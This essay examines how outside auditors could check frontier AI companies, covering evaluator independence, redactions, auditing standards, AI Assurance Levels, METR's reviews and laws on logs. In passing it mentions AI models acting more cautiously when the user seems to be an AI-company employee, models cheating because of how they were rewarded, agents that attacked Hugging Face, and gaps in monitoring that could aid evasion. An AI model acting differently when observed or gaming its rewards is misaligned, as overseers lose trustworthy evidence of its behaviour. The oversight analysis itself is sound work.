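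Embedding an evaluator in a company could distort some measurements. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same, and that models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a model may respond to an evaluator who uses a company's machines and account as it would to an employee. Repeating part of the test from an ordinary customer account would show whether this changes the results.

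### Security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator who knows how a laboratory trains its best model could take that knowledge to a rival, and a detailed account of a monitoring system's gaps would help anyone trying to evade it. Employees' access is also a poor guide to what is safe to share with evaluators, who are useful because they lack the contracts, equity and careers that tie employees to the company.

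The same facts can be both secret and relevant. For example, the way a company rewards its model in training may be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model cheats. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such cases lead to arguments and redactions. Amodei says that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI has accepted a similar rule for Apollo. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and outsiders can't see the removed text to judge the company's reasons. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

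Some protections barely interfere with the evaluation. For example, the researchers in the monitoring review used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Other proposals would interfere more. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Watching evaluators would discourage staff from speaking freely. The ban on working elsewhere would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, and random assignment removed that kind of dependence in Gujarat.

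Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection, and considers cryptography and secure hardware as ways to provide it. Enclaves like those Trask and colleagues tested suit a fixed set of prompts, but are less useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask.

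Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Indian Express that outside experts already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property. Her comparison shows that secrecy and inspection can coexist, but not that inspectors may publish everything. Inspectors in those industries keep much of what they read confidential, and the public relies on them because they answer to someone other than the manufacturer.

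### Employees who talk

Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Apollo can suggest people to interview at OpenAI, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't discuss a problem with them without OpenAI knowing.

Employees have seen that sharing information can lead to dismissal. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak in his case was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. He also said that OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members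 a memo critical of its security. OpenAI said that it did not dismiss him for raising concerns, including with the board, and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

Both sides have a stake in their account, and outsiders have seen too little evidence to decide between them. But both agree that he gave an internal document to people outside the company and lost his job. That is probably enough to make a cautious employee avoid talking to an assessor, unless the company has told staff in writing that they may.

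### Who audits the auditor

An auditor's report is also a record controlled by its writer. If such records can't be trusted, someone has to check the auditor, and then someone has to check the checker. These checks need not be expensive. If each level repeats a random 20% of the work of the level below, a $100,000 audit needs a $20,000 check, then a $4,000 check, then an $800 check, and the total never exceeds $125,000 however many levels are added.

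Each level only has to check enough reports to make lying unprofitable, on average, for the level below. By the earlier rule for random checks, the share of reports checked must exceed the gain from lying divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. Suppose an auditor keeps a client worth $500,000 by reporting a false pass and would lose a business worth $2 million if caught. Back-checks that always find a false pass then have to cover more than 20% of reports. If a random draw assigns the clients, the auditor has no client to keep, and the gain may shrink to a bribe of perhaps $50,000. Back-checks on 2.5% of reports would then be enough. The two halves of the Gujarat package may have strengthened each other in this way, though the experiment can't confirm it.

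Back-checks would work for parts of an AI audit. A second team could regrade a random fifth of the transcripts or repeat one experiment in five. The agreement would also have to require the company to keep the same model version and logs available. Neither team would catch a mistake in the shared plan, such as looking only at the wrong week.

Rotation limits how long an auditor has to grow close to a client, but it doesn't help much if the client picks the replacement. Gujarat already restricted how many years in a row an auditor could return to the same factory, and most violators still passed. Rotation also loses knowledge, since the METR team needed six days to understand how OpenAI's agents were organised, and a new team every year would have to start again. A company could rotate the people who sign the report and keep some of those who know the systems, although those who stay are the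 most likely to have become friendly with the client.

Having several auditors can help a great deal or make things worse, depending on who controls publication. Suppose each of five auditors would independently pass an unsafe system 30% of the time. If the company can choose which report to publish, it will have at least one pass to publish 83% of the time. If all five reports must be published, the system will get five passes only about 0.2% of the time, though that figure would be higher if the auditors used the same AI tools or saw the same selected files. OpenAI's assessors mostly have separate tasks. Apollo and METR may both notice misbehaviour that arose in training, but no second team will repeat Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

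Someone with their own interests still has to appoint the auditor at the top of the chain. A regulator may want to avoid a scandal over a system it approved, and an insurer may prefer strict findings that justify higher premiums. Public inspection avoids the problem of appointment because rivals, critics and graduate students can check the same material without permission. Dominus found the fault in ForecastBench's index this way.

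Few companies will allow an evaluator to publish details of their current training methods, but much of what is secret now will be of little use to a competitor in three years. An evaluator could publish a hash of the full report now, as with a private test, and release the text when the redactions expire, so that readers can see what the company removed. A company that expects the full text to be released has a reason to redact only what it can defend later.

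## Grades of assurance and what the law requires

Every outside audit of an AI company so far has accepted some of the company's claims without verifying them. Financial auditors have the same problem, because most of what they examine comes from the client. To deal with this, they rank evidence by reliability and state how much confidence their conclusion deserves.

### How accountants rank evidence

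ISA 500 is the international standard on audit evidence. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), contains five general comparisons. The right-hand column below applies each one to AI.

| More reliable | Less reliable | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent outside source | Evidence from inside the company | A bank's record of an agent's payments, against the agent's own log |
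| Internal records under effective controls | Internal records without them | A log that the agent's engineers can't edit, against one that they can |
| What the auditor obtains directly | What the auditor hears or infers | Running the safety test, against asking staff how it went |
| Documents | Spoken statements | An incident ticket written that day, against an interview a month later |
| Originals | Copies and converted versions | The raw transcripts, against files converted for the auditor |

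These are tendencies, and the standard includes important exceptions, such as an independent source who may not know the subject. Under the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor evidence, and questioning staff is ordinarily not enough to show that an account is free of material error. When auditors use information the company produced, they must evaluate whether it is reliable enough, which can mean obtaining separate evidence that it is accurate and complete.

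Where an auditor should start depends on the error they are looking for. To check whether a company has overstated its debts, an auditor can start from the debts it recorded. That list doesn't help the auditor find debts the company left out, so they check later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an AI agent's log doesn't help an auditor find actions that were left out of it.

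ISA 500 also treats the same outside organisation differently depending on who asked for its work. A property firm that publishes regional prices for anyone to use is an "external information source". If the firm values one company's buildings at that company's request, it is a "management's expert", and the auditor has to evaluate its objectivity. By analogy, a report that a developer commissioned from an evaluator should be treated differently from the same evaluator's public leaderboard.

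IAASB (2026), the international board that writes the standard, is revising it and in August published a draft for comment until 15 December. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary from the Australian standards board, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it as they do now. The draft names five attributes to think about: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Under its work plan, IAASB (2026) aims to finish the text in the last quarter of 2027. It wants to allow at least 18 months after approval before the new standard takes effect, so the existing one will probably apply until about mid-2029.

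### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants who check something other than past financial statements, such as a claim about an AI system, work under the standard ISAE 3000. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether anything came up that suggests a material error. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out that the risk never falls to zero, so absolute assurance does not exist.

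A developer might claim that its model refused at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests. An auditor who reran the test, regraded the answers and confirmed the model version might write, "In our opinion, the model refused at least 95 requests." An auditor who read the developer's report, interviewed two engineers and looked at ten transcripts could write only, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model refused fewer than 95."

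The two sentences sound similar, but they can differ greatly as evidence. The definitions contain no percentages, so suppose that the fuller work would expose 95% of false claims and the lighter work 50%, and that neither ever rejects a true claim. A clean conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 20 after the fuller work and 2 after the lighter work. A reader who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to about 95% in the first case and 67% in the second.

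ISAE 3000 also classifies engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, another party, often the company, measures and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor measures. Either kind can give reasonable or limited assurance, so "limited" describes how much work the auditor did, not who measured. If the auditor can reach neither level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the standard requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

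### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea to companies that develop the most capable models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor sees more and relies on fewer assumptions.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents, a few key staff, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company states about its practices | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
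| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs and training data, computing records, safety documents, staff from several departments, for months | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | All models including their weights, any decision or process, continuous monitoring, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
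| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Only that no evasion technique exists that the best-resourced designers have never thought of | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1, the auditor words the conclusion in the negative form used for limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence and checks that customers get the model that was tested. Audits at these first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud.

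A higher assurance level also covers more of the company. An accurate audit of one product can still give the wrong picture of the company's overall risk. For example, a careful audit of OpenAI's public products in July 2026 could have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It is technically hard to account for all of a company's computing power, which is necessary to rule out a hidden training run. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it ran and formally verified recording software. Other obstacles are organisational. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor, and the auditor must be able to examine anything it chooses. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The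 AAL-3 date now looks optimistic because the pilots at OpenAI are short and limited.

### METR's reviews on the scale

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomous misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first assessments at AAL-1.

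METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's argument held up, using redacted and unredacted drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. Access to the unredacted text gave METR an advantage over the public, but it still had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's statements. An auditor at AAL-2 would have needed to check most of those statements directly, so the review falls below that level. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

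The review of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 also fits AAL-1, though nearer the top of that level. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had its own measurements of the model's time horizon, made for another purpose. Access to unredacted safety arguments is typical of AAL-2, but the company's written answers are still its own statements.

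A third case shows that independence and assurance are different. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. None had the right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. Readers can therefore be more confident that METR published what it thought. AAL-1 again seems the right level, though, because they can't be much more confident that METR saw everything, and METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

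METR's October 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it included staff interviews, although the data were Anthropic's own.

### What a reader needs to grade a report

A reader can do this kind of grading only if the report describes how the work was done. *Audit Cards* lists six things evaluators should disclose: who they are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The paper scores 20 reports on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account.

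| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

The reports were most complete about the test and least complete about the evaluators' position, the information a reader most needs to assign an assurance level. Thirteen of the 20 had nothing on access and resources, and none gave a full account. Reporting varied even within Google DeepMind, whose four documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the items. Reporting may have improved since early 2025, when the last of the 20 appeared.

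The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that had no outside review still earns full marks for that item if it states and justifies this. This is sensible because a reader who knows about a weakness can allow for it.

To place a report on the AAL scale, a reader also needs to know which conclusions depend on the company's statements, whether the tested version matches the deployed one, and who could cut or approve the text. It also helps if evaluators state, as *Audit Cards* suggests, what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training. If a report leaves out something that a level requires, the reader should assign the highest level that the disclosed facts support.

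METR (2026) published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review, one for each version of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the review process and how the two versions differ. It did the same for its review of Anthropic's arguments about automated research. This practice is useful because it lets readers see what changed after Anthropic revised its text.

### What the law asks for

Most existing rules require either a record or an auditor, and seldom specify both well. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that requires a record. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these articles requires a second party to record events, so a firm could comply with a log written only by its own software,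 even though such a log cannot by itself show that nothing is missing.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to testing their models themselves and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through it. A company can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it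 must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Requiring more caution when there is no outside evaluation is sound, but the company itself decides how much to add.

American measures concentrate more on the auditor. Under SB 315 in Illinois, annual audits start in 2028. An audit passed in January would reveal little about a model released in June. Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or twice-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, a separate review for each major release or incident, and continuous monitoring of a model's behaviour.

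California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence would make a false certificate more valuable, so by the earlier rule for random checks, more certificates would need checking. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register can help exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to what they need to inspect.

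The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes the right components, but a company that breaks it faces embarrassment, not a legal penalty. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement with six technology companies that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor working under the accord could still produce good evidence if the company gave it enough access, and the AAL scale would apply to its report just as it would to one required by statute.

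*Audit Cards* examined 21 governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. If a law requires an audit but doesn't require the report to describe the auditor's access, outsiders may therefore be unable to judge how much assurance the report provides.

### When the record is missing

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 of them, independent checking of results in only 4, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. The sample was not representative, and a control missing from public documents may still exist inside a company. But Shi and DiFranzo reasonably worry that the burden of proving an error can fall on the people least able to inspect the system.

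One response to a missing record is to treat it as neutral, which leaves the claim undecidable, as with the lost hour of permission logs in Zhao's email case. This is right if honest and dishonest firms lose records equally often, because the loss then has a likelihood ratio of 1. It would be a poor rule on its own, because firms would benefit from losing records that incriminate them.

Suppose accidents destroy 2% of logs, and firms that broke a rule also delete 30% of the logs that survive. A log is then missing in 31.4% of cases with a violation and 2% of cases without one, a ratio of nearly 16. If the chance of a violation was 10% beforehand, a missing log raises it to about 64%. If accidents instead destroy 20% of logs, the ratio is only 2.2, and the chance rises to about 20%. A missing log is therefore much stronger evidence against a firm with reliable storage than against one that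 often loses data.

This gives firms an incentive to keep bad records in general, because doing so could make their silence less suspicious. Treating the loss of a record as a separate fault, as Zhao recommends, counteracts that incentive if the penalty is large enough. If a log would prove a $5 million violation and losing it costs $100,000, a dishonest firm saves $4.9 million by losing it. A fine large enough to remove that saving would be harsh on a firm that lost the log by accident, unless the firm could avoid the fine by producing a copy that someone else kept.

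The harshest option is to count a gap in the record against the party that should have kept it. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. For a careless loss, the court can order only what is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The rule doesn't apply if the information can be replaced from elsewhere, which is another advantage of having a second party record the same information.

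The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further. If an injured person has a plausible case and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer had bad intent. But the AI Act only requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, so a victim who discovers the harm in the seventh month may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the log.

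Under IAASA's auditing standards, management's refusal to provide a requested statement is itself evidence. An auditor who can't obtain enough evidence limits or withholds the opinion, but doesn't have to conclude that the accounts are false. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disagreements.

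The best rule for gaps in a record probably depends on who is making the claim. If a company wants customers to believe its agent always gets permission, any gap should count against it, whatever the cause, because nobody is entitled to a clean audit opinion without evidence. If someone accuses the company of breaking the law, a gap should count against it only if it had a duty to keep the record and either refused to hand it over or can't explain the loss. A record-keeping penalty is enough when the loss was accidental and the company has a credible explanation.

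### Small firms and paper compliance

Higher levels of assurance cost more, and the largest companies can afford them most easily. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A $450,000 audit would take 15% of the revenue of a company with $3 million in sales, but less than 0.005% for one with $10 billion.

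The objection is strong against applying the same duty to everyone. It is weaker against Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which recommends AAL-1 for companies within about a year of the most capable models and AAL-2 for the most advanced few. Some small developers would still fall within the first group. Lawmakers could help them by paying for audits from a central fund, as in Gujarat.

Compliance only on paper is the harder problem, as Gujarat's old audit reports showed. Brundage and colleagues recognise that AI audits could become a box-ticking exercise and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would need to do back-checks, because it could not tell from the reports alone whether they were accurate.

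Rules can also avoid some paperwork by requiring records that would look different if something had gone wrong. A delivery log kept by an outside mail provider is one such record, whereas a 200-page policy on supervising agents reads the same whether or not anyone follows it. For a small firm that already uses such a provider, keeping the log for an auditor may cost very little.
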